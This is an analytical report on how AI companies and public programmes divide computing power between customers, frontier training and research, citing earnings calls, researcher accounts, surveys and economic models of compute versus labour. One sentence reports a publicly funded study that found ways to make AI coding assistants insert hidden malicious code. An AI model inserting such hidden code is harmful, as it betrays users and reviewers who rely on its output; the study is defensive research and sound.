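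The formula also predicts that, with a one-for-one exchange, ten times as many requests should raise the computing used for both training and inference about 3.2-fold, because training that reduces the computing needed per request is more worthwhile when a model is heavily used. Over a year or more, rising demand can therefore increase the computing used for this kind of training, even if a sudden surge takes chips away from it.

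Erdil assumed that the developer knows future demand, that it can adjust the trade-off freely, and that a unit of compute costs the same in either use. In practice, demand is uncertain and inference is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. Compute also gets cheaper over time, which favours inference because it happens after training. Erdil thought the argument was most likely to fail because developers had run out of known techniques for making a model cheaper to run. If inference still used most of the compute at that point, more training would not help.

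In this argument, "training" means producing the model that customers use, not the experiments that take up most research compute. In 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs and $1.8 billion on inference, so final runs took about 22% of the two combined. The two amounts are within a factor of ten of each other, as Erdil predicted, but well short of equal. OpenAI's 2025 spending is only weak support for the argument, even though it was split roughly evenly between research and serving, because most of the research money went to things other than final training runs.

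### What reasoning models and agents have changed

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. It was the only entry in the 2023 survey without an estimated range. It has since become one of the main ways to get better answers, and it makes each request more expensive.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI governance, argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that growth in the computing used to answer requests differs in important ways from growth in training. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user. If training costs $100 million, the cost per request is 10 cents over a billion requests and 1 cent over ten billion. Extra reasoning that adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer adds the same amount however many people ask. Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's analysis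 but replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so the burden may not last.

Reinforcement learning further complicates Erdil's tradeoff between training and inference compute. Developers use it to teach models to reason at length, which improves their answers but increases the compute needed to produce them. Training and inference compute then rise together instead of substituting for each other.

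Agents take more chip time to serve mainly because they read so much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, if they all ran a large open model called Kimi K2.6, could write 20 billion tokens a second when the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. That falls to 500 million when it reads 128,000, as in a long programming session. A token written by an agent in a long session can therefore take about 40 times as much chip time as one written in a short chat. A company whose customers move from chatting to agents needs far more chips to serve the same number of people.

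### What Microsoft and Alphabet tell investors

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that new GPUs go first to the company's own AI products, M365 Copilot for office work and GitHub Copilot for programming (Microsoft, 2026). Research and development comes next, and Azure, the cloud business, gets the remainder. Azure had grown 39% in the latest quarter, and Hood said growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

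That sets a minimum on the sales Microsoft gave up. Azure's revenue rose 41% to more than $100 billion in the year to June 2026, so it averaged about $18 billion a quarter the year before. One extra percentage point of growth is therefore worth roughly $180 million a quarter. Hood gave no upper limit, and the figure covers chips for the Copilots as well as for research, so it doesn't show how much revenue Azure lost to research alone.

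Taken literally, a fixed order of priority conflicts with the theory, because the least valuable use of Copilot is unlikely always to be worth more than the most valuable use of Azure. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, came closer to the theory on the same call when he said "we don't want to maximize just one business of ours". He wanted the combination of customers and research that would be worth most over the long term. Nadella had spoken in October 2025 of turning some business away because Microsoft had to fund its own research and models, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

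Microsoft has limited freedom to divide its chips between customers and research, because customers have already contracted for many of the GPUs it is buying, for most of the chips' useful life. It can mainly decide how to use uncommitted chips and whatever capacity its engineers can free. On the July call, Microsoft (2026) reported that efficiency gains and faster installation had freed some capacity for Azure, and that it sold this capacity to customers almost at once.

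Hood had a reason to stress short supply. In January, investors wanted to know why Azure had grown more slowly than they hoped, and a chip shortage would worry them less than weak demand. But securities law punishes false statements to investors, so a specific claim like the one about 40% growth deserves more trust than a general remark that demand is strong.

In March 2026, Alphabet told investors that it expected "approximately half or just over half" of that year's machine-learning compute to go to Google Cloud (Alphabet, 2026). Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company collects requests from every part of the business, estimates the return on each, and reallocates chips if demand turns out differently. Because most internal work runs on Google's own TPUs, the company can move capacity between teams fairly easily.

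The other half isn't Google's research share, because it also covers search, YouTube, advertising and the Gemini app.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained in April how the company chooses between projects when it is short of chips. He said on the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that planning starts with the compute Google DeepMind needs to develop frontier models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do", followed by the needs of Search, YouTube and Cloud. Cloud's revenue had grown 63% to $20 billion, and Pichai said it would have been higher with more capacity. In February, on the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), he had predicted a shortage lasting all year.

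Both companies say they give up cloud sales to protect research. Neither has published how many chips research receives, so outsiders can check these stated priorities only against researchers' accounts.

### Rationing inside Google

Some of Google's researchers describe a much tighter supply than Pichai's answer might suggest. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes several who left. Andrew Dai noticed in 2025 that Gemini could not tell who was winning a board game from a photograph. Dai wanted to work on the problem but concluded that Google would not provide enough compute, and left to found the company Elorian.

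Google once divided some of its research compute through an internal market, which is close to the textbook method. Researchers at Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, received credits to buy chip time at a price that moved with demand. They pooled their credits and borrowed those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Researchers in such a market give up an experiment when its price exceeds what it seems worth. But the price reflects what researchers want, which may differ from what would earn Google the most.

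Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, Dai said, but the pool shrinks when the company trains a large model. Researchers who want more compute tend to choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini. In 2024 a large training run, itself a kind of research and unrelated to customer demand, led Google to pause some other research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

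Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, felt that Google gave too little compute to the later stages of training, where reinforcement learning takes place. Antonoglou left in 2024 to co-found ReflectionAI. Anna Goldie says Google offered her more compute to try to keep her. She left anyway, and her new company obtained about as much as Google had offered. Google evidently could find more chips when it wanted to keep a researcher, so its priorities partly explain the limit on her earlier work.

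These witnesses are not a representative sample of Google's researchers. Dai, Antonoglou and Goldie all founded companies that need to attract staff and investors, so they benefit from saying that researchers have more freedom outside Google. Researchers who got the chips they wanted had less reason to leave or to talk to a journalist. But the witnesses' accounts are consistent with each other, and Google did not deny the rationing in its reply, saying that a rigorous process directs compute to the most important priorities.

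That reply is compatible with both Pichai's principle and the complaints. DeepMind can receive a large and growing share of Google's chips while many of its researchers get less, if Gemini takes most of the increase. Even a precise figure for Google's research share would not show this, because it would not distinguish one huge training run from a thousand small experiments.

The best-known case concerns Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, October 9, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back. Less than two years later, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards, in June 2026 (Axios, *AI lab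 musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026).

The case shows that even a researcher whom Google valued that highly could lose chips to a competing project. It is weaker evidence of how Google divides chips between customers and research, because the other project may well have been research too. Shazeer left after the cut, which suggests that it contributed to his departure but doesn't prove it. He may also have had other reasons to join OpenAI.

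SemiAnalysis argues that Google Cloud won its internal fight with Gemini for compute and that DeepMind, after many departures and poor allocation, is no longer a frontier developer. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* also links the researchers' frustration to a quarter in which Cloud grew 82%. Fast cloud growth and unhappy researchers would both follow if Google had moved chips from research to customers, or if it had added chips everywhere but researchers' ambitions had grown faster than the supply. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, offers some support for the second explanation in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, which quotes him as saying that researchers "need a lot of chips" to test new ideas at a large enough scale.

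### Promises and surges at OpenAI, and delivery at Alibaba

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, over four years.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team around that time. Leike had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders over priorities, and Fortune's sources were anonymous, but both described a shortage of computing capacity.

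The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it applied to a fixed amount of compute at a company that was growing very fast. If that amount was close to the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI ran at the end of 2023, a fifth of it was 40 megawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI ran two years later. OpenAI also never made clear how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so even a full log of its chip use might not have shown whether it kept the promise.

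Outside checks on how companies divide their compute are still rare. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable before METR had reached any conclusions on it.

Customer demand can quickly take chips from research. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and it became popular much faster than the company expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told Bloomberg that the company had borrowed compute from research and slowed down other features to keep up. This closely matches the second row of the example above, in which demand jumps and no extra chips are available. Altman was explaining why OpenAI needed enormous new data centres, so he had a reason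 to emphasise the shortage, but he was also admitting that the company had planned badly.

Pressure from customers seems to have lasted longer at Alibaba. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of its Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while at Qwen "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". Unlike Z.ai and MiniMax, which had few customers, Alibaba has a large cloud business and many users. American export rules limit the chips it can buy to serve them.

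Lin gave no numbers, and "delivery" could include preparing models for release as well as running them. As the head of a research team, Lin also had an interest in asking for more chips. But Lin knew Qwen's situation firsthand, and the comparison with OpenAI was unflattering to Alibaba.

Insiders can report things that company accounts don't record, such as which project lost its chips and who decided. They are much less useful for measuring how chips are split between customers and research, because a researcher whose request was refused rarely knows how the rest of the company's chips are used, and executives who do know choose which facts to release.

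### Signs of shortage in 2026

Rental prices are harder to colour than testimony, because somebody has to pay them. They rose about 30% in 2026, and Hood mentioned prices in the spot market, where customers rent chips at short notice, as visible evidence of the shortage. Some contracts were much dearer than the average. According to Tech Brew, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment:

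$$\frac{\$920\ \text{million}}{110{,}000 \times 730} \approx \$11.46\ \text{per GPU-hour}$$

If all the chips are Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, the price is about $4.60 per H100e-hour. The price in Anthropic's May agreement with SpaceX was about $3.06, and Epoch AI assumed $1.95 for the end of 2024. Equipment other than GPUs accounts for some of the difference, so the chips alone cost less than $4.60.

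Google owns more AI compute than any other company, so the deal shows how much it valued additional capacity. In theory, a company that rents chips at a given hourly price should refuse them to any project whose last hour is worth less than that price. At $4.60 per H100e-hour, an experiment that takes 100,000 H100e-hours needs an expected value of about $460,000, compared with $195,000 at the 2024 price of $1.95. Projects like Dai's therefore became more expensive to approve.

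Developers have also limited how much customers can use. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that Anthropic had reduced quotas during peak hours and encouraged people to work at other times. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so an extra request costs them nothing, and quotas limit their use instead of prices. Moving work to quieter hours also reduces the number of chips the company needs at the peak.

Large customers, like Google's own researchers, have run short of computing capacity. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that Google could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. Meta, which had been using Gemini to find scams and harmful posts, asked its employees to use fewer tokens.

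Epoch AI compared supply and demand for the whole market. To estimate supply, it calculated how fast the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, then adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs. It estimated supply at 6 billion tokens a second for typical agent work, in which the model reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, and found that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year.

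Epoch AI estimated what demand would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta, or as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers. The result was 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The total number of tokens AI services process for all purposes was growing about tenfold a year.

At those rates, demand grows almost three times as fast as supply. Demand would overtake a supply of 6 billion in four or five months if it started at the high estimate of 4 billion, or in a little over three years if it started at the low estimate of 200 million. Epoch AI understated supply by counting only Blackwell chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI compute, and overstated it by assuming that all of them served customers. If half did research instead, the shortage would arrive about eight months sooner.

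The growth rates are also uncertain. Token counts combine small, cheap models with large ones, and some of the tenfold growth came from lower prices. Epoch AI also assumed that the model stayed the same, although smaller models can increasingly do work that once needed larger ones. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models while everyday users move to cheaper ones.

Google is planning for similarly fast growth. Amin Vahdat, who leads its AI infrastructure, told staff in November 2025 that Google must double its serving capacity every six months, Fortune (2025) reported. That is fourfold growth a year, well above the 2.6-fold growth in the world's stock of AI compute. Google expected part of the increase to come from more efficient chips and models. Any remaining increase would have to come from new chips, other companies' share of the world's stock, or capacity Google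 uses for other purposes, including research.

Some claims about the shortage can't be taken literally. PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* reports that the head of Google AI Studio, a service for software developers, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. At 1% a day, the gap would be 38 times as large after a year, and at 5% a day it would be more than 50 million times as large.

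The technology analyst Benedict Evans considers the shortage temporary. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he points to a trillion dollars or more of planned spending on data centres and rapid gains in efficiency. He also attributes the shortage of early 2026 to sudden demand from a single use, software development. But new supply may come late. A JPMorgan analysis cited by Tech Brew found that, as of May 2026, builders had not started work on over 60% of the data centres due in 2027.

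A few developers already have more capacity than they want. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, citing brokers who arrange chip rentals, that some AI start-ups may have committed to too many servers. The brokers see these deals firsthand, but they earn money from them and deal mostly with companies that want to change how much capacity they have, so their accounts show that surpluses exist but not how large they are.

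Some start-ups can have spare chips during a general shortage. A start-up that reserved chips for a product nobody wanted still has to pay for them, and it should rent them out if another company will pay more for an hour of use than that hour is worth to the start-up's own research. High rents make that more likely, so subletting could be a symptom of scarcity. If the start-ups had to accept much less than they were paying, that would be better evidence that the shortage was ending, and experiments too speculative to justify at 2026 rents would become affordable again.

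## What surveys and public programmes show about access outside the large companies

At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, an experiment that takes 100,000 H100e-hours costs about $460,000. Few universities could pay for many of those. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), a typical leading university in the American states that win relatively little federal research money spent $6.1 million on all its computing research in a year, and one such experiment would take nearly 8% of that. In the other states, the typical figure was $14.9 million, and the experiment would take 3%.

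### What researchers say holds them back

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, surveyed American AI researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Micah Musser and colleagues published the results in 2023. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same answers, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The centre compiled a list of about 31,000 people, most of whom had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and received 410 complete and 123 partial replies. If it wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than 2% answered. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities.

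Respondents were more concerned about talent than about compute. Ninety percent said talent had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

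Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, found much more frustration. In April 2024 they spread a survey by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and 50 academics at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. On a scale of 1 to 5, 66% rated their institution's computing 3 or less. One respondent waited two or three days for chips, and a professor at a liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster.

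The surveys disagree partly because different people answered them. The CSET list covered all of AI, including robotics and other fields where many projects need little compute. A survey about computing that spreads through social media probably attracts people who are short of compute. The CSET data support this explanation, because the respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough, and the academics among them worried most of all.

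The questions also differed. CSET had respondents weigh compute against talent and data, while Khandelwal and colleagues asked only about compute. The same researcher could truthfully call talent the bigger problem in the CSET survey and rate the local cluster 2 out of 5 in the other. The surveys were also two years apart, and in that time large language models became the focus of much of the field. Nobody seems to have put the CSET questions to a similar sample since, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference is due to timing.

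CSET found that academics and industry researchers used similar numbers of GPU-hours, but the amount of computing done in an hour depends on the chip. The RTX 3090, a desktop chip common in universities, does 70 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the A100, a data-centre chip, does 310 trillion. Two researchers who report the same hours could differ more than fourfold in the computing they did.

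The largest recent survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), collected details of 312 papers on large general-purpose models from 229 first authors. The researchers recruited them through university mailing lists and social media, offering a $20 gift card. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs. The researchers also examined 5,889 papers accepted by eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. Among those that reported GPU counts, the median was four, but a few huge projects raised the mean to 46.

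These numbers understate how much computing research takes. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs reported in the paper with the number the author gave them, and 46% of the authors had used more than they reported. Some had not counted GPUs used for experiments that were left out of the paper. The sample also contains only finished papers, so it misses projects that nobody started for lack of chips.

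Surveys from 2026 add little about researchers. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) reports ten responses from people in Britain who run or fund research computing. Futurum Group (2026), an analyst firm, asked business decision-makers what most limited the growth of their data-centre computing, and 26% named the supply of AI chips. That result doesn't measure researchers' access to computing. The 2024 survey of 50 academics is still cited. Allen and Taufer used its figures in November 2026, and *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) gives the same 66% for "scientists" in general.

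The same paper reports, citing another source, that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power for complex tasks. If the figure is even roughly right, surveys of American or European academics cover only the better-off among the world's researchers outside the large companies.

Researchers inside the large companies can run short of chips too. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was wanting more GPUs. But a team at Nvidia or Google that runs short is competing for part of an enormous fleet, while most academics have nothing comparable to draw on.

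### Who builds the notable models and owns the large clusters

Of the 95 notable AI models from 2025 that Epoch AI identified, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and companies and universities built five together, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI had 19. Epoch AI picks the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or many citations, so the list is not a census. It measures who builds important models, a narrower question than who does important research. Of the papers on large models that Hao and colleagues counted, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company.

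Ownership of large clusters has also shifted towards companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems, each of which, when it started up, had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading system at the time. Companies owned less than 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and joint projects made up the rest. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at a US national laboratory. By March 2025 the largest publicly owned system, El Capitan, had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus.

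The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it covers government machines better than company ones because governments publish more about theirs, so the true private share is probably above 80%.

The public share has probably fallen since. Public-sector computing power grows 1.8-fold a year, according to the page for Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* dataset, while the world's stock recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If both rates hold, the public share will fall by almost a third every year, from 15% to about 10% after one year and 7% after two.

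Academics with money can rent computing hardware from cloud companies, so company ownership alone doesn't prevent them from using it. But 85% of the respondents to Khandelwal's survey had no cloud budget, so the option to rent helps them little.

### The American programme

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free access to computing, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic science, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, as Mann Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*.

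The NAIRR Pilot's application rules are fairly light. Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026), in *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*, say that proposals are under three pages and can be submitted at any time. At least two reviewers read each one, and a committee then assigns successful proposals to machines, sometimes granting less than the team requested. Applicants get a decision within three months, and successful ones get access one to three weeks later. For small start-up projects, NAIRR Pilot (2025) promised capped amounts of computing within two weeks.

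CSET estimated the pilot's initial capacity at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. This assumes that each H100 performs 754 trillion operations a second. With the 989 trillion that Denain and Wu used for 16-bit numbers, the equivalent would be about 3,800 H100s. The pilot had 29,000 GPUs, so most of them must have been much slower than an H100. Some of the machines were also used for other kinds of science.

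When the NAIRR pilot began, its 5,000 H100e were about a twentieth of OpenAI's roughly 103,000. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million, and 5,000 was 0.3% of that, though this comparison is rough because NAIRR's capacity has changed since 2024. The Texas centre that helps run NAIRR has a new supercomputer, Horizon, with 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 10,000 H100e. Even if NAIRR users had all of Horizon as well as the original 5,000, they would have less than 1% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity.

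Companies donate part of what NAIRR offers. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised one million H100 hours, which is equivalent to running 114 chips for a year. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could provide the same amount in about 35 minutes. The partners also include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, whose models some NAIRR users study. A team that wants only government-funded machines can ask for its proposal not to be shared with the companies.

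In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. The money can be spent on running and coordinating the programme but not on hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for bids.

A national programme can also mainly serve the universities that already have the most resources. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the leading research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on NSF's shared national machines from 2014 to 2023. Those universities have staff who help with applications, and more of their researchers have projects big enough to need a supercomputer.

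### British and European programmes, and campus machines

Britain's AI Research Resource is a set of public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. One application route, which closed in January 2026, offered each project 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours to use within six months, according to UKRI, the national research funder. That is equivalent to running 11 to 34 GPUs continuously for the six months, several times what Khandelwal's typical respondent could use, and for much longer.

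The European Union's AI factories pair public supercomputers with staff who help researchers and companies use them. The EU had chosen 19 sites by October 2025, and start-ups and small companies can apply for free time. JUPITER in Germany, the largest machine in the network, has about 24,000 GH200 chips and also runs climate models and other simulations. It added substantially to the EU's computing capacity. In March 2025, before it opened, Pilz and colleagues could find the equivalent of only 50,000 H100 chips in the EU's public and private sectors combined, though their coverage was low and the real total was several times higher.

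Most academics rely on much smaller systems. Stanford's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale* describes a cluster of 248 H100 GPUs that serves more than 190 research groups. Utah is installing 264 H200 GPUs for the whole state under a $50 million partnership.

| Public or university capacity | Approximate H100e | Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
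| Marlowe, Stanford | 248 | 0.014% |
| Utah's state machine | 264 | 0.015% |
| NAIRR pilot at its start | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Horizon, Texas | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 1.4% |

### How start-ups get chips

Cloud credits are one way for a start-up without much revenue to get computing capacity. Cloud companies give young firms a fixed sum to spend on their services, in the hope of keeping them as customers. At the $3.06 per H100e-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, a credit of $100,000 would buy 45 H100e for a month. That is enough to adapt an existing model or test a product, but not to train a large model from scratch. A start-up would probably pay more per hour than Anthropic, so its credit would buy less.

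Some investors provide chips along with money. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up a cluster of 2,512 H100s in 2023 for companies they backed. A start-up they backed could therefore use ten times as many H100s as Stanford has in Marlowe. Well-known founders can instead raise the money, as Anna Goldie did after leaving Google.

Most others rent capacity, often from specialised clouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* considers such firms probably the most important owners of AI chips after the hyperscalers. Other start-ups lease capacity from cloud companies and use it to run models for paying customers. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that these start-ups now struggle to lease enough capacity and that some have started to buy hardware. Buying protects them from rising rents, but they must pay upfront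 and will be left with ageing chips if the shortage ends.

### How much frontier research outsiders can do

No academic group has the computing capacity to train a frontier model. The final training run for GPT-4.5 probably took about 184 million H100-hours. The whole NAIRR pilot, with 5,000 H100s, would have needed more than four years to complete that run, even if it had served no other users.

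Limited access to computing matters most when researchers try to check what companies say about their models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Rather than unlimited computing for everyone, the paper calls for enough for universities to test claims and identify risks without depending on the firms they evaluate.

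Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. Without that code, outsiders couldn't repeat most of those training runs even if they had enough chips.

Most research on large models does not involve training one from scratch. Of the papers Hao and colleagues classified, 13% were mainly about that first stage of training, 36% adapted existing models, and 49% studied how models behave or perform when they run. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. One respondent to the CSET survey deliberately chose projects that needed few resources and saw "several lifetimes worth" of such projects.

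Public compute already supports some research on risks. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team that found ways to make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Another NAIRR project, at Northeastern University, lets researchers across the country examine how large language models process information internally without needing their own clusters.

Training smaller models also takes less computing power than many academics assume. Khandelwal and colleagues chose models whose developers had published full training details, timed a few training steps on hardware that universities own, and calculated how long the complete run would take. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Four A100s would need 41 days with ordinary settings, but 18 with the best combination of known software techniques. The table gives the fastest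 times for four sizes of the same model.

| Pythia model | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

Only the better-equipped respondents could keep four GPUs for weeks, so many respondents could not have done even the 18-day run. A proper comparison of two training methods would take at least two such runs. Newer chips help a great deal, but only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.

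Well-funded nonprofits can go further. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits this to careful selection of training data. But Grok 4 came out in 2025, and the leading models are now well ahead of it.

The evidence is mixed on whether more compute makes academic work more influential. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited papers, though the number of GPUs alone mattered less. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying papers on language processing. Its main analysis uses the 5,360 of 13,921 papers that reported both the type and the number of GPUs. Famous institutions attract both chips and citations, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show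 that having more chips leads to more citations.

Outsiders can therefore do a lot of useful research with a few GPUs, as long as somebody else pays to train the models and makes them free to download. In 2025 the most common way to release a notable model was through an interface that lets outsiders send it requests but not download it. Researchers can test how a model answers this way, but they need its weights to study its internal workings or to retrain it and see what changes.

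## What experiments and statistics show about how far research depends on compute

Researchers who are short of chips can choose projects that need less compute, test ideas on smaller models or think longer before each run. In each case labour replaces compute, and AI systems could make research labour very cheap. Published estimates differ widely on how much faster AI research would go if AI systems supplied almost unlimited labour while the number of chips stayed the same. One reason is that the estimates use different definitions of the need for compute.

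### A formula for trading labour against compute

Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any mix of inputs. Most of the debate about AI research uses the constant-elasticity form:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is the effective research effort, which sets the pace of progress. K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. The chips that run AI researchers count towards L. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters relative to labour at the starting point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other.

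Suppose the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, so F is also 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, every exponent is −1 and the formula becomes

$$F = \frac{1}{0.5/K + 0.5/L}$$

A hundred times as much labour makes research 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, times as fast. Unlimited labour reduces the second term to zero and leaves 1/0.5, so research can go at most twice as fast. With an elasticity of 5/6, or about 0.83, the inner exponents are −0.2 and the outer one is −5. Unlimited labour then leaves 0.5⁻⁵, so research can go at most 32 times as fast.

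| Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | 3,200 | No ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and adding labour to a fixed amount of compute eventually stops producing gains. They are substitutes when it is above 1, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The elasticity makes little difference if labour only doubles.

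The ceilings also depend on the weights. For a company that minimises its costs, γ equals compute's share of research spending at the starting point. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two-thirds. With γ at two-thirds, the ceiling of 2 falls to 1.5 and the ceiling of 32 to 7.6.

Even without a ceiling, progress may fail to speed itself up. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any extra hardware. That requires returns to research above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Ho and Whitfill estimate the returns from yearly growth rates (in natural logarithms) of 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for OpenAI's compute spending and 0.85 for its staff:

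$$\frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

If AI systems add only labour, and labour has a weight of one-third, the effective return is a third of this, or about 0.3. Dividing by three also brings all of their other estimates below 1, including those that started above 1. This calculation assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which nobody has established.

### Estimates from four AI companies

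Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies bought. They collected yearly data up to 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). If a company minimises its costs, the production function implies that

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

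Here w is a researcher's pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. If the price of compute halved relative to pay, a company would use 1.4 times as much compute per researcher with an elasticity of 0.5, and six times as much with an elasticity of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate the elasticity from the slope of a line fitted to the data.

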